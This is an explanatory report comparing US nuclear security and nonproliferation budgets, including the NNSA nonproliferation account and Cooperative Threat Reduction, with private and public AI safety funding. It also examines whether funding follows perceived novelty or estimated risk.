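# Nuclear security and nonproliferation spending compared with AI safety funding

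## What is being compared, and who pays for it

Nuclear security and nonproliferation programs guard nuclear material and try to keep nuclear weapons from reaching more states or terrorist groups. AI safety is a younger field of research, testing and policy that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Both fields deal with disasters that are unlikely in any one year but would be enormous. Governments pay for nearly all of the nuclear work, and the private donors who supplemented them have cut back. AI safety is funded mainly by private donors, whose giving is growing fast, while public budgets remain small. The United States alone spends over two billion dollars a year on nuclear nonproliferation and over twenty billion on its warheads. Private grants to reduce nuclear risk total tens of millions of dollars, while AI safety grants reached roughly half a billion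 in 2025.

One explanation for this pattern is that attention and money go to dangers that seem new rather than to those experts rate as most serious. Testing this requires comparable spending figures, which budget documents rarely give directly.

### Four kinds of nuclear work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving radioactive material or the facilities that hold it. This includes fences at research reactors and radiation detectors at border crossings. Nonproliferation is the effort to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, through export controls, diplomacy and safeguards (IAEA inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts civil material to bombs). Arms control limits the arsenals that states already have.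 The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), a catalog of treaties, lists arms control and nonproliferation as separate tools of US strategy. Weapons maintenance means designing, producing and refurbishing warheads. The comparison keeps this spending separate because it buys weapons, although deterrence may also prevent nuclear war, as its supporters would argue.

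Government accounts do not match these distinctions exactly. In the United States, most of the relevant money passes through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency within the Department of Energy. Its Weapons Activities account pays for warheads. *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Nikitin 2024) describes the programs in its Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) account: removing weapons-usable uranium and plutonium from civilian sites, securing material abroad, supporting safeguards and treaty verification, researching ways to detect foreign weapons programs, and maintaining emergency teams for nuclear or radiological incidents. The emergency and counterterrorism work was part of Weapons Activities until the request for fiscal year (FY) 2016, so any unadjusted chart of the DNN account that spans that year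 shows a jump caused by the accounting change.

The account's mix of programs also matters within a single year. For FY2027 the administration requested a 1% increase for the account as a whole. Within that total, the nonproliferation programs proper would lose 10% and counterterrorism and incident response would gain 29%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

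### Who pays

National budgets are the largest source of funding for nuclear security and nonproliferation. Legislatures approve this funding, usually for a year at a time, and can decline to renew it.

International bodies depend on assessed contributions, which are membership dues set by a formula. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) starts from the scale on which states pay for the United Nations, raises the largest payer's basic rate from 22% to 25%, and adjusts most of the others so that the total comes to 100%. The agency then calculates a separate bill for safeguards, for which many states long paid a reduced share while a group of 32 covered the balance. The proposed total for 2026 was about €439 million, including €172 million for safeguards. Members are legally obliged to pay their dues, but the penalty for not paying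 is weak. A member more than two years behind loses its vote, and Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, complain that the United States and China, which together owe 45% of the budget, have increasingly paid late. Members can also make voluntary contributions for purposes they choose.

Foundations and individual donors have no obligation to give, and they can start or stop within weeks. A single donor can provide much of a field's funding. Some donors support both causes. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, runs one fund for nuclear weapons policy and another for frontier AI.

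Companies play very different roles in the two fields. In the nuclear field, they mostly receive public money as contractors who run laboratories and build facilities, and the DNN account includes a line for contractors' old pension obligations. In AI, the companies that build the most capable systems also employ many of the people who work on making those systems safe.

Funders sometimes pool their money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Adding the institute's programs to the donors' grants would count some of the money twice.

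### How an American budget becomes money

Most of the nuclear spending is American, and the US budget process produces several figures for the same program in a single budget year. *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (Saturno, 2023) describes the steps in that process.

Agencies send their estimates to the president, who submits a consolidated budget request to Congress early in the session. The request has political weight but no legal force; Saturno calls it "only a request to Congress." Congress then works on two kinds of law. An authorization creates or continues a program and may specify an amount for it, but it supplies no funds for programs of this kind. The NNSA's authorization is in the annual defense authorization act. An appropriation supplies the funds, or more exactly "budget authority," which is permission to sign contracts and hire people for whom the Treasury will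 later pay. The NNSA's appropriation is in the annual energy and water bill. Before either law is enacted, committees in each chamber publish their own versions, with further figures that newspapers may report as though Congress had approved them.

The DNN account for FY2027 shows how far apart the figures can be. The amounts come from the Congressional Research Service's July 2026 review.

| Stage | DNN amount | Does it release money? |
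|---|---|---|
| FY2026 appropriation, enacted January 2026 | $2.37 billion | Yes |
| FY2027 request, April 2026 | $2.39 billion | No |
| House Appropriations Committee bill, May 2026 | $2.08 billion | Only if it becomes law |
| House and Senate Armed Services Committee authorization bills, June 2026 | $2.39 billion each | No, even if enacted |

The request would raise funding 1% above the level in the FY2026 law, while the House appropriators' bill would cut it 12% below that level.

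The fiscal year begins on October 1, and Congress usually hasn't finished its regular spending bills by then. It instead passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that funds agencies until the regular bills are ready, typically at about the previous year's level. For FY2026, the regular bill became law on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). For FY2027, Smith (2026) reported on September 1 in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* that Congress had passed a stopgap lasting to December 11 and that none of the twelve regular bills had cleared both chambers. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its versions of those bills on November 16.

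Any comparison of a request with an enacted sum should be labelled as such, because the stages differ so much. Nikitin correctly reports that the FY2025 request for DNN, $2.47 billion, was 4.5% below the $2.58 billion enacted for FY2024, and she labels both figures. But the administration had requested only $2.51 billion for FY2024, so its request fell by about 2%. An administration that always requests slightly less than Congress provides will appear to propose a cut every year, even if the enacted budget never changes.

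Money carried over from earlier years complicates the enacted figures too. Many federal appropriations lapse if an agency does not commit them in time, but most of the NNSA's do not expire. According to the GAO's *Financial Management* (2022), a review by Congress's auditors, the agency carried about $10.9 billion into FY2022. Such balances grow when appropriations arrive late, projects are delayed, or Congress provides more than an agency requested. Little of the NNSA's money was very old, so a large balance is weak evidence that an agency has more than it can use.

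Carryover can reverse the direction of a trend. In FY2023 the lines of the DNN account totaled $2.61 billion, of which Congress appropriated $2.49 billion and $123 million came from prior-year balances. In FY2024 the lines totaled $2.60 billion, of which Congress appropriated $2.58 billion and $20 million came from prior-year balances. The appropriation rose by almost 4% while the total for planned work fell slightly.

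Congress can also fund a program outside the annual cycle. A 2025 budget law passed under the fast-track procedure called reconciliation gave the NNSA an extra $3.89 billion for Weapons Activities. The FY2027 request for that account is 35% above the regular FY2026 appropriation. The increase is 13% if the extra money is counted toward FY2026, when the NNSA planned to commit most of it.

### What inflation does to a flat budget

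A sum in current dollars is the cash figure for its year. A sum in constant dollars is adjusted for inflation so that different years can be compared. Suppose a program receives $100 million every year while prices rise by 3% a year. After three years, goods that cost $100 million at the start cost $100 million × 1.03³, or about $109.3 million. The program's $100 million then buys about 91.5% (100 ÷ 109.3) of what it did at the start, a loss of about 8.5% in purchasing power without any cut to its budget in current dollars.

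Some funders choose this outcome. Carlson and Tilemann describe how the Geneva Group, an informal caucus of the main Western contributors to international organizations, pressed in the 1980s for "zero real growth," meaning budgets that rose only with prices, and later for "zero nominal growth," meaning budgets fixed in cash terms. Their opinion column argues for more money, but *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), a more neutral briefing from the VCDNP, a Vienna research center, also finds that the agency's budget has not kept pace with the tasks its members give it.

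### What counts as AI safety funding

For AI safety, the comparison counts grants and public budgets for research, testing and policy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It excludes general AI research and projects that put AI to good use, so only part of a donor's AI funding may count. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports a broad AI portfolio, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts $10 million of that as safety grants in 2025.

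The AI safety figures exclude what AI companies spend on safety internally, unless a figure is labeled as including it. Companies do not publish this spending under a common definition, and it would be hard to define, because training a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. The nuclear figures have a roughly similar gap, since they exclude what power companies pay to guard their own plants. But much of the technical work on AI safety happens inside the companies, so a total without their spending covers only the outside money available to the field and understates the overall effort.

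Some cases are hard to classify. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit whose grants count, although its wealth consists largely of a stake in OpenAI. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised UK researchers computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years. Manifund, a grantmaking platform, leaves that pledge out of its main table, which is reasonable because NVIDIA set the price itself and is giving no cash.

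The amounts a donor announces, approves and pays can differ, much as requested and enacted government budgets do, and the announced amount is the most likely to make the news. Manifund's table lists what funders gave in 2025 and what they are expected to give in 2026, and many entries are best guesses. The largest, $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is based on a plan that covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programs and had paid out nearly $200 million.

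### The claim, in a form that evidence could contradict

The claim to be tested is that money follows perceived novelty rather than estimated risk. Without clear definitions, the claim is compatible with almost any evidence, because a supporter can call whatever attracts money "new." Its terms therefore need definitions that someone could apply before looking at the budgets.

Perceived novelty is how sharply public discussion of a danger has risen above its usual level. One way to measure it is to divide a year's volume of press coverage by the yearly average for the previous ten years. By this measure, nuclear weapons can become new again after a test or a war scare, even though they date from 1945.

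Estimated risk is the probability of a specified harm within a specified period, multiplied by the size of the harm. The estimates used are those a named survey or forecaster published before the funding decision. A 1% chance of an event that kills a billion people is a risk of ten million expected deaths. The estimates for both fields are contested, and those for AI can't draw on a record of past catastrophes. The comparison therefore tests whether funding tracks the estimates available at the time, without judging whether those estimates were right.

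A problem is neglected if it receives little money for its size, measured as annual spending from all sources divided by estimated risk. If the ten-million-death risk attracts $100 million a year, it receives $10 per expected death, and a problem that receives $1 per expected death is more neglected. A donor who wants the next dollar to do the most good has reason to favor neglected problems. Neglectedness is the rival explanation hardest to separate from the novelty claim, because new problems are usually neglected, so a donor drawn to novelty and a donor looking for underfunded problems may make the same grant.

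The two motives predict different patterns of funding as a field ages. Grants driven by novelty should fall once coverage settles down, even if risk estimates hold steady, while grants driven by estimated risk should change when the estimates do. A large funder's departure makes an old field more neglected but no newer, so if neglectedness drives funding, other donors should step in. The MacArthur Foundation's departure from nuclear work is close to an experimental test of that prediction.

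Funders are also likely to differ in how they respond to headlines and forecasts. A formula based on the UN scale sets each state's share of IAEA dues, so neither can change that share. Members can decide only the size of the total and their voluntary contributions on top. Congress starts each year from the previous year's appropriation. Private donors are the least constrained, so if novelty affects funding at all, the effect should appear first in their grants.

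## Cooperative Threat Reduction after the Soviet collapse

Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) is the US Defense Department program that helps other countries secure or destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Many people still call it Nunn-Lugar, after the two senators who sponsored it. Congress created it in December 1991, less than four months after a failed coup in Moscow. By then American foundations had spent eight years funding research on how to avoid nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and one of the researchers they supported helped draft the law.

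### From a failed coup to a law

In August 1991 hardliners failed to overthrow Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet Union was soon breaking apart, with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Most were in Russia, but Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus held what would have been the world's third, fourth and eighth largest arsenals. Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, met Gorbachev shortly after the coup attempt and became convinced that the United States had to help keep the weapons under control. With Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, he proposed a package that combined weapons dismantlement with humanitarian aid. According to Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), a review of memoirs, foundation documents and scholarship, the White House gave the package little support and opponents treated it as foreign aid. Nunn and Aspin withdrew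 it in mid-November.

Less than two weeks later, the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a narrower plan that Nunn sponsored with Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. Congress attached it to the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*. In the part titled the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, lawmakers identified three dangers: that the breakup would leave the weapons in unsafe or destabilizing hands, that someone would seize, steal, sell or use them, and that weapons, parts or expertise would leave the region.

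The act let the president transfer up to $400 million from the Defense Department's existing FY1992 funds, but provided no new money. The transfers could come from operations and maintenance or from the working-capital balances that finance the department's internal purchases, but not from training or depot maintenance. Because an authorization alone does not release funds, Congress also had to permit the transfer in an emergency appropriations measure. A separate provision allowed up to $100 million for flying in food and medicine.

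In the Senate debate, opponents of the aid argued that defense money should pay for American forces and that help with dismantling old weapons would free Soviet money for building new ones (Woolf, 2012, *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*). The sponsors tried to meet the second argument with conditions. Before any recipient got help, the president had to certify that it was committed to spending substantial sums of its own on dismantlement, limiting military modernization to legitimate defense needs, and keeping material from destroyed warheads out of new ones. The president also had to certify that the recipient was committed to helping Americans verify the destruction, complying with arms control agreements, and respecting human rights.

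Such commitments are hard to enforce, and money saved on one thing can be spent on another, so the objection had some merit. But it assumes Moscow would otherwise have paid for the work itself. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) describes Russia in 1992 as lacking the money and political will to secure its weapons and materials alone. If so, American aid replaced little Russian spending in the early years.

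### What the foundations contributed

Carnegie Corporation of New York did the most of any foundation to prepare the idea, and in 1983 it began a grant program called Avoiding Nuclear War. In its own history of these grants, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) describes their purpose as filling gaps in knowledge about US-Soviet relations and nuclear policy. The MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, a smaller funder, also took part.

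The timing of these grants gives mixed support to the idea that funders favor new issues. Carnegie started its program during intense public discussion of nuclear war, but MacArthur made its $5 million grant in 1989, when the Cold War was easing and the danger was no longer new.

The grants supported researchers at Brookings, Harvard and Stanford. In November 1991 a Harvard team led by the physicist Ashton Carter had just finished *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how control over the Soviet arsenal might fail if the country broke up. On November 19 Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and two colleagues to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter stayed to draft the bill with the senators' aides. Two days later he briefed 16 senators over breakfast, and several who had opposed the Nunn-Aspin package changed their position.

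The failure of one bill and the success of the next don't show how much Carter's briefing mattered, because too much else changed in those days. Lugar's support made the plan bipartisan, and the sponsors separated the weapons money from most of the humanitarian aid. Soviet visitors, including the deputy minister responsible for atomic energy, had also come to Washington to ask for help, and Nunn's and Lugar's aides were already working on a similar scheme. Soskis concludes that Nunn might well have passed a similar bill without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as fast. That seems the fairest reading. The grants supplied technical detail and an existing circle of people who trusted one another, when a few months' delay could have mattered a great deal. The MacArthur Foundation's *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* offers weaker evidence for its own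 grantees' role, since it places their talks with the two senators "around 1992," after the law had passed.

Philanthropy continued to influence the program after the vote. Carnegie helped pay for a trip to Russia and Ukraine in March 1992. After the trip, Nunn and Lugar persuaded Congress to let the program fund defense conversion (moving arms factories to civilian production), environmental cleanup and housing for discharged missile officers. Carter and William Perry, another Carnegie grantee, later ran the program from the Pentagon, Perry as secretary of defense.

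### How the program works

The United States must sign an "umbrella agreement" with the partner government before the Pentagon can spend money in the country. The agreement sets out the legal protections for American personnel and the customs rules for equipment. The two governments then agree on projects, and the Defense Department hires contractors to carry them out. The 1991 act required the department to use American technology and technicians where feasible, so the partner mostly receives equipment and services. Congress also required 15 days' notice before the administration committed any funds, and quarterly reports on its spending.

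Some projects destroy weapons, for example by cutting up missiles or dismantling submarines. Others protect what remains by guarding warheads in storage and transit or building a secure store for material taken out of them. Verification requires that Americans can enter the site, see the work and confirm that the partner is using the equipment as agreed. Russian secrecy made this access a source of friction from the start.

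In the program's early years, Congress made money available faster than officials could spend it. The GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (July 1992) reported no shortage of funds, but most of the $400 million was not yet tied to specific projects. Negotiators were still working on agreements, and several US agencies had to coordinate their policies. Congress extended the transfer authority into FY1993 and doubled the limit to $800 million, although officials had spent little of the first sum. Spending sped up only in the mid-1990s, when the Clinton administration gave the program more support and began asking for direct appropriations.

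### What the program achieved

By December 2009, according to a tally by Lugar that Soskis reproduces, the program had eliminated 768 intercontinental ballistic missiles, 498 missile sites, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 32 nuclear submarines and 155 bombers. It had also destroyed 960 metric tons of chemical weapons. The tally lists 7,514 nuclear warheads as dismantled or eliminated, but "deactivated" is the safer word, because removing a warhead from a missile does not by itself destroy it. In Russia the program destroyed missiles and other delivery systems and helped move and guard warheads.

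Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. This may be the most important result of Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), because three new nuclear states would have been very hard to disarm later. CTR paid for much of the dismantlement, though the three governments also won security assurances and other benefits for giving up the weapons.

The tallies measure completed work, some of which would have happened anyway. The START arms reduction treaty obliged Russia to destroy many of its launchers, so American money probably made the destruction faster and more certain. The tallies also omit the thefts that better-guarded storage prevented, because no one can count them.

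The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued after the first urgency had passed that the program had done "relatively little" and that projects such as officers' housing did nothing to curb proliferation. The new Republican majority in the House shared these doubts. For FY1996 the House Armed Services Committee cut the program to $200 million, the Senate approved the full request, and the two chambers settled on $300 million. The same Congress sided with the critics on housing and banned spending on it, along with environmental cleanup. The later tally contradicts the charge that the program accomplished little, but it does not settle whether housing served the program's purpose.

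### The budget and its changing purpose

The early figures below come from Woolf. The FY2014 and FY2015 figures are from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, in its *Fiscal Year 2016 Budget Estimates* (2015). The FY2022 and FY2024 figures are appropriations recorded by OpenOMB, a site that publishes White House spending approvals, on its page for the 2022 account and in its *Cooperative Threat Reduction Account* (2024). The last two figures are from the *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026) by the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department). The constant-dollar column uses US consumer prices, with inflation assumed to be 3% a year after 2024.

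| Fiscal year | Stage | Current dollars (millions) | 2024 dollars (millions, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Transfer limit | 400 | 890 |
| 1993 | Further transfer limit | 400 | 870 |
| 1996 | Authorized | 300 | 600 |
| 2002 | Requested | 403 | 700 |
| 2012 | Authorized | 508 | 690 |
| 2014 | Actual | 581 | 770 |
| 2015 | Enacted | 365 | 480 |
| 2022 | Appropriated | 345 | 370 |
| 2024 | Appropriated | 351 | 350 |
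| 2026 | Enacted | 283 | 270 |
| 2027 | Requested | 221 | 200 |

The FY2027 request for Cooperative Threat Reduction is 45% below the first year's limit in nominal dollars and about 77% below it after inflation. Congress authorized just under $9 billion for the program in its first two decades. The FY2014 figure may include money carried over from earlier years, so it is not strictly comparable with the appropriations for surrounding years.

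Funding for Cooperative Threat Reduction lasted well beyond the shock of the Soviet collapse in 1991. The program's 2012 budget was larger than its initial budget in nominal terms, and about three-quarters as large after adjusting for inflation. Its supporters kept finding new reasons for it. In the mid-1990s they pointed to reports of Russian nuclear material on the black market and the danger that terrorists could obtain it, and after September 11, 2001, terrorism became the main argument.

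Between FY2002 and FY2004, Cooperative Threat Reduction funding for eliminating strategic weapons in Russia fell from $133 million to $58 million. Funding for a Russian plant to destroy chemical weapons rose from $50 million to $200 million, and funding for biological work rose from $17 million to $54 million. The drop in strategic weapons funding was partly due to a delay in spending earlier funds. President George W. Bush had declined to certify that Russia met the program's conditions, which blocked new contracts until Congress let him waive the requirement. The unspent money reduced the need for new funds in FY2004.

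Biological work made up nearly 60% of the CTR budget in the FY2016 request, leaving roughly $150 million for nuclear and chemical work combined. The biological work had begun with the Soviet biological weapons complex, but by then it covered laboratory security and disease surveillance, particularly in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The CTR total is therefore a poor measure of nuclear spending after about 2003. The shift is consistent with the view that funding follows the newest fear, but the older nuclear projects were also nearing completion, and the two explanations cannot be distinguished from the totals alone.

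### Why the program shrank

Completed work accounts for some of the decline. By 2013 the projects to destroy Russian launchers and protect warheads were already winding down, and Russia could afford many of the remaining tasks. The Congressional Research Service also describes the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons after September 2013, a one-time job that probably raised CTR spending in FY2014 and made the next year's fall look steeper.

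Cooperation with Russia ended before all the work was done because Russian officials no longer wanted American contractors inside sensitive military sites, even if that meant losing the money. The umbrella agreement dated from 1992, and in mid-2012 the United States proposed extending it on much the same terms. In October Russian officials signaled that they would let it lapse, and it expired in June 2013. Some nuclear security projects continued under a narrower arrangement, which did not involve Russia's Defense Ministry and excluded the elimination of strategic arms, the protection of warheads and the unfinished chemical weapons projects.

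The US Energy Department expected to go on securing nuclear material with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. But in late 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea and relations had collapsed, Moscow announced that it would no longer accept American help in protecting weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. In the defense law for FY2015, Congress had set 2018 as the date for finishing such work, which suggests that lawmakers expected it to take several more years. The House had also tried to make further cooperation conditional on Russian forces leaving Ukraine. After Moscow's announcement, Congress's bill for FY2016 barred new nonproliferation assistance to Russia unless the energy secretary issued a waiver.

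The program's budget fell by $216 million between FY2014 and FY2015. After accounting for rising prices, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency put the reduction in work at $227 million, or 39%. Russia's withdrawal can explain only part of the decline, because its Defense Ministry had left before FY2014 began and about half of the program's work was outside the former Soviet Union by 2013. Congress first allowed projects outside the region for FY2004, over objections in the House. The first such project destroyed chemical weapons in Albania.

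Congress held the budget near $350 million for almost a decade afterward, while inflation reduced the program's purchasing power by about 27% between FY2015 and FY2024. The more recent reductions are deliberate. The FY2027 request is 37% below the FY2024 appropriation in cash terms, and neither finished projects in Russia nor Russian obstruction can explain the drop, since both date from the previous decade. The Department of War says the latest cut aligns spending with the 2026 National Defense Strategy and shifts more of the burden to allies. The same request increases funding for training with foreign forces by 49%, mainly for exercises in the Indo-Pacific.

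## The US nonproliferation budget since the Cold War

Cooperative Threat Reduction is now a small part of U.S. nonproliferation spending. The NNSA's Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) account received $2.367 billion for FY2026, more than eight times as much as Cooperative Threat Reduction but 8% less than the $2.581 billion Congress had provided two years earlier. The $2.390 billion requested for FY2027 would reverse little of that cut, and funding for the nonproliferation programs within the account would fall further.

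### Why the long series misleads

The work covered by the NNSA's nonproliferation account has changed since the agency began in 2000. For years the account funded construction of a plant in South Carolina to turn surplus weapons plutonium into power reactor fuel. The United States had pledged to dispose of 34 metric tons of this plutonium and planned to use the plant to do so. As Nikitin recounts, cost estimates rose sharply, the Obama administration proposed ending the project in its FY2017 budget, and the Energy Department stopped construction in 2018. Disposing of American plutonium serves nonproliferation, but the plant's cost overruns did not protect material elsewhere. A spending chart that includes the plant overstates what other programs received during its construction and makes its cancellation look like a retreat from nonproliferation.

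Counterterrorism and incident response moved from Weapons Activities to the nonproliferation account in FY2016, which raised the later totals. By FY2023 this work made up $470 million, or 18%, of the account's planned spending. Comparisons with totals from before FY2016 need to exclude it from the later years or add it to the earlier ones.

The United States kept spending construction money on plutonium disposal after 2018. The replacement plan was to dilute the plutonium with an inert mixture and bury it in New Mexico, which required new equipment in South Carolina. By the FY2024 request, the estimated cost of the construction project had risen by $155 million and its completion had been delayed to 2030. Congress appropriated $199 million for it between FY2023 and FY2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to most of the dilution program, and the NNSA is now terminating the construction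 project. According to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the equipment will go to a plant that makes plutonium cores for warheads.

### Surges and interruptions

Nonproliferation work took on new urgency after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because officials feared that terrorists would obtain a nuclear weapon. In February 2005, George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin met in Bratislava and agreed to speed up security improvements at Russian nuclear sites. In 2009, Barack Obama called for securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and leaders met at four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016 to report progress.

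The account totals are not enough to determine how much money each event added or how long the increase lasted, because construction of the fuel plant overlapped with the last years of the Bratislava work and with all four summits. The counterterrorism transfer also came just before the final summit. A sound estimate would require comparing the budget lines for securing material abroad with the administration's plans before each event.

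Congress has included a bar on work in Russia in appropriations since FY2015. The bar's effect is hard to measure because the counterterrorism transfer added money to the account a year later, just as the Russian work was ending.

The effect of the war in Ukraine is easier to trace because Congress provided the money in separate emergency laws. The NNSA received $35 million in September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion, and $126.3 million that December. Together these equal about 6.5% of the regular FY2023 appropriation. According to Nikitin, the programs' work in Ukraine that year improved physical and computer security at nuclear power plants, helped secure and monitor 36 facilities with highly radioactive sources, and supplied border agencies with detection equipment. Both chambers included another $149 million for the NNSA in their versions of the Ukraine package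 that became law in April 2024.

None of this produced a lasting rise in the regular budget. Global Material Security, the subprogram that protects nuclear and radioactive material and combats smuggling, received $533 million in FY2023, $524 million in FY2024 and $492 million in FY2025. Funding may rise in response to new alarm, but ordinary emergency budgeting would explain the pattern equally well, since detectors and fences cost more to install than to maintain.

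Congress does not always fund work on new threats. In FY2023, the nonproliferation account included $20 million for a Bioassurance Program, which the Energy Department intended to use its laboratories to counter emerging biological threats. The administration requested $25 million for FY2024, but Congress provided nothing and prohibited the National Nuclear Security Administration from setting up the program.

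### The account since FY2023

The figures below begin well after the counterterrorism transfer and the end of the fuel plant. Those for FY2023 and FY2024 come from Nikitin, and the later ones come from the Department of Energy. The constant-dollar rows use the same inflation adjustment as the CTR table.

| Millions of dollars | FY2023 enacted | FY2024 enacted | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 requested |
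|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material Management and Minimization | 464 | 496 | 328 | 328 | 266 |
| Global Material Security | 533 | 524 | 492 | 525 | 391 |
| Nonproliferation and Arms Control | 231 | 212 | 227 | 212 | 214 |
| Research and development | 768 | 766 | 778 | 809 | 819 |
| Construction | 72 | 77 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Counterterrorism and incident response | 470 | 503 | 531 | 531 | 686 |
| Contractor pensions and Bioassurance | 76 | 23 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
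| Paid from earlier years' balances | −123 | −20 | 0 | −49 | 0 |
| **Account total** | **2,490** | **2,581** | **2,396** | **2,367** | **2,390** |
| Account total, 2024 dollars | 2,560 | 2,580 | 2,330 | 2,230 | 2,190 |
| First four lines together, 2024 dollars | 2,050 | 2,000 | 1,770 | 1,770 | 1,550 |

After inflation, the FY2027 request is 15% below the FY2024 appropriation. The four nonproliferation programs would have 23% less than in FY2024, while counterterrorism and incident response would have 25% more.

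Much of the decline came in FY2025, when funding for Material Management and Minimization fell by $168 million. This subprogram removes weapons-usable uranium and plutonium from civilian sites and disposes of surplus American material. The Biden administration had requested a reduction, mainly because it expected the subprogram to need less money, but Congress cut $49 million more than requested. Congress also gave Global Material Security $52 million less than requested. The decline therefore began before the current administration's first budget request.

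Research and development has fared best of the four nonproliferation programs, and its share of their spending would rise from 38% in FY2023 to 48% under the FY2027 request. Its largest budget line, at $318 million, is for detecting nuclear explosions, including with sensors on satellites. Those sensors also serve military missions, which may help protect their funding. Nonproliferation and Arms Control supports IAEA safeguards, reviews export licenses and develops ways to verify treaties. Its budget has stayed between $212 million and $231 million in cash terms, so inflation has reduced what it can buy.

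### What the FY2027 request would change

The request would cut the nonproliferation programs, including construction, by $194 million (10%) and increase counterterrorism and incident response by $154 million (29%). Payments toward the pensions of former laboratory employees would rise by $14 million. The net change is a decrease of $26 million. The account still shows an increase of $23 million because Congress used $49 million in old balances to pay for part of the FY2026 program, and the request uses none. Total funding for planned work would fall by 1% before inflation and by about 4% after it.

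Global Material Security would take the largest cut, $135 million, or 26%. Its funding for protecting nuclear sites and material abroad would fall 29%, to $61 million. Radiological security and smuggling detection would each lose about a quarter of their funding.

Congress has set the end of 2027 as the target for eliminating American blood irradiators that use cesium chloride, a radioactive powder that terrorists could spread with a dirty bomb. The radiological cut comes in FY2027, the last full budget year before that date. The Congressional Research Service notes that the defense authorization bills from both armed services committees would let the NNSA pay the full cost of replacing such machines. Paying more for each replacement would strain a smaller budget unless the program has enough money left over.

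The 19% reduction in Material Management and Minimization is less clearly a retreat from nonproliferation. Its largest component is a $68 million cut to plutonium management, mainly because a facility at Los Alamos National Laboratory would move to the weapons program. Work there would continue, but to support the production of warhead cores. Excluding plutonium management and construction, the cut to the nonproliferation programs is 7%.

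Funding for removing nuclear material from other countries would rise 83%, to $69 million. The department plans to send a mobile system to Norway to dilute its remaining highly enriched uranium. It also plans to develop equipment for removing spent reactor fuel at short notice. During the year, it expects to remove 15 kilograms of weapons-usable material from partner countries or confirm its disposal.

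Funding for converting research reactors would fall by 18%. By the end of FY2025 the program had converted 111 reactors and isotope production facilities away from highly enriched uranium or verified that they had shut down. It now also supplies uranium fuel for advanced American reactors, and part of the FY2027 money would pay a contractor to recover usable uranium from scrap. Diluting weapons-usable uranium to make this fuel reduces a proliferation risk, but recovering scrap that is already below weapons grade mostly helps the reactor industry. Even this budget line is therefore an imperfect measure of nonproliferation effort.

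Nearly all of the counterterrorism increase would go to the subprogram that manages the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, a group of scientists and technicians who respond to nuclear and radiological incidents. The subprogram also studies how to disable improvised or stolen weapons, traces the origin of seized material and evaluates what information about nuclear weapons AI models contain.

The request would shift money from protecting material where it is stored to dealing with a threat after that protection has failed. The case against the shift is that it cuts the cheaper and more reliable stage of defense to pay for a later one. Guards at a known site have an easier task than a team searching for a hidden device. Emergency teams are still useful, because they can also respond to accidents and to weapons from countries that would never admit American guards. The department's justification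 describes the whole account as a shield for the American homeland, which may explain why domestic response fared better than security work abroad.

### Whether carried-over money fills the gap

The NNSA explains the cut to Global Material Security by saying that the program still has money to spend. Congress provided more for FY2026 than the administration had requested, and the agency plans to use the extra in FY2027, which it can do because the money does not expire. The department gives the same reason for the lower reactor conversion figure.

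Covering the whole reduction in Global Material Security would take about $135 million in unspent funds, just over a quarter of the program's FY2026 appropriation. That is possible for one year. But if a temporary surplus explains the cut, the program's budget should recover once the surplus runs out, and the department projects only $398 million for FY2028 and $423 million for FY2031. The FY2031 figure is almost 20% below the FY2026 appropriation in cash terms and about 31% below it after adjusting for 3% annual inflation.

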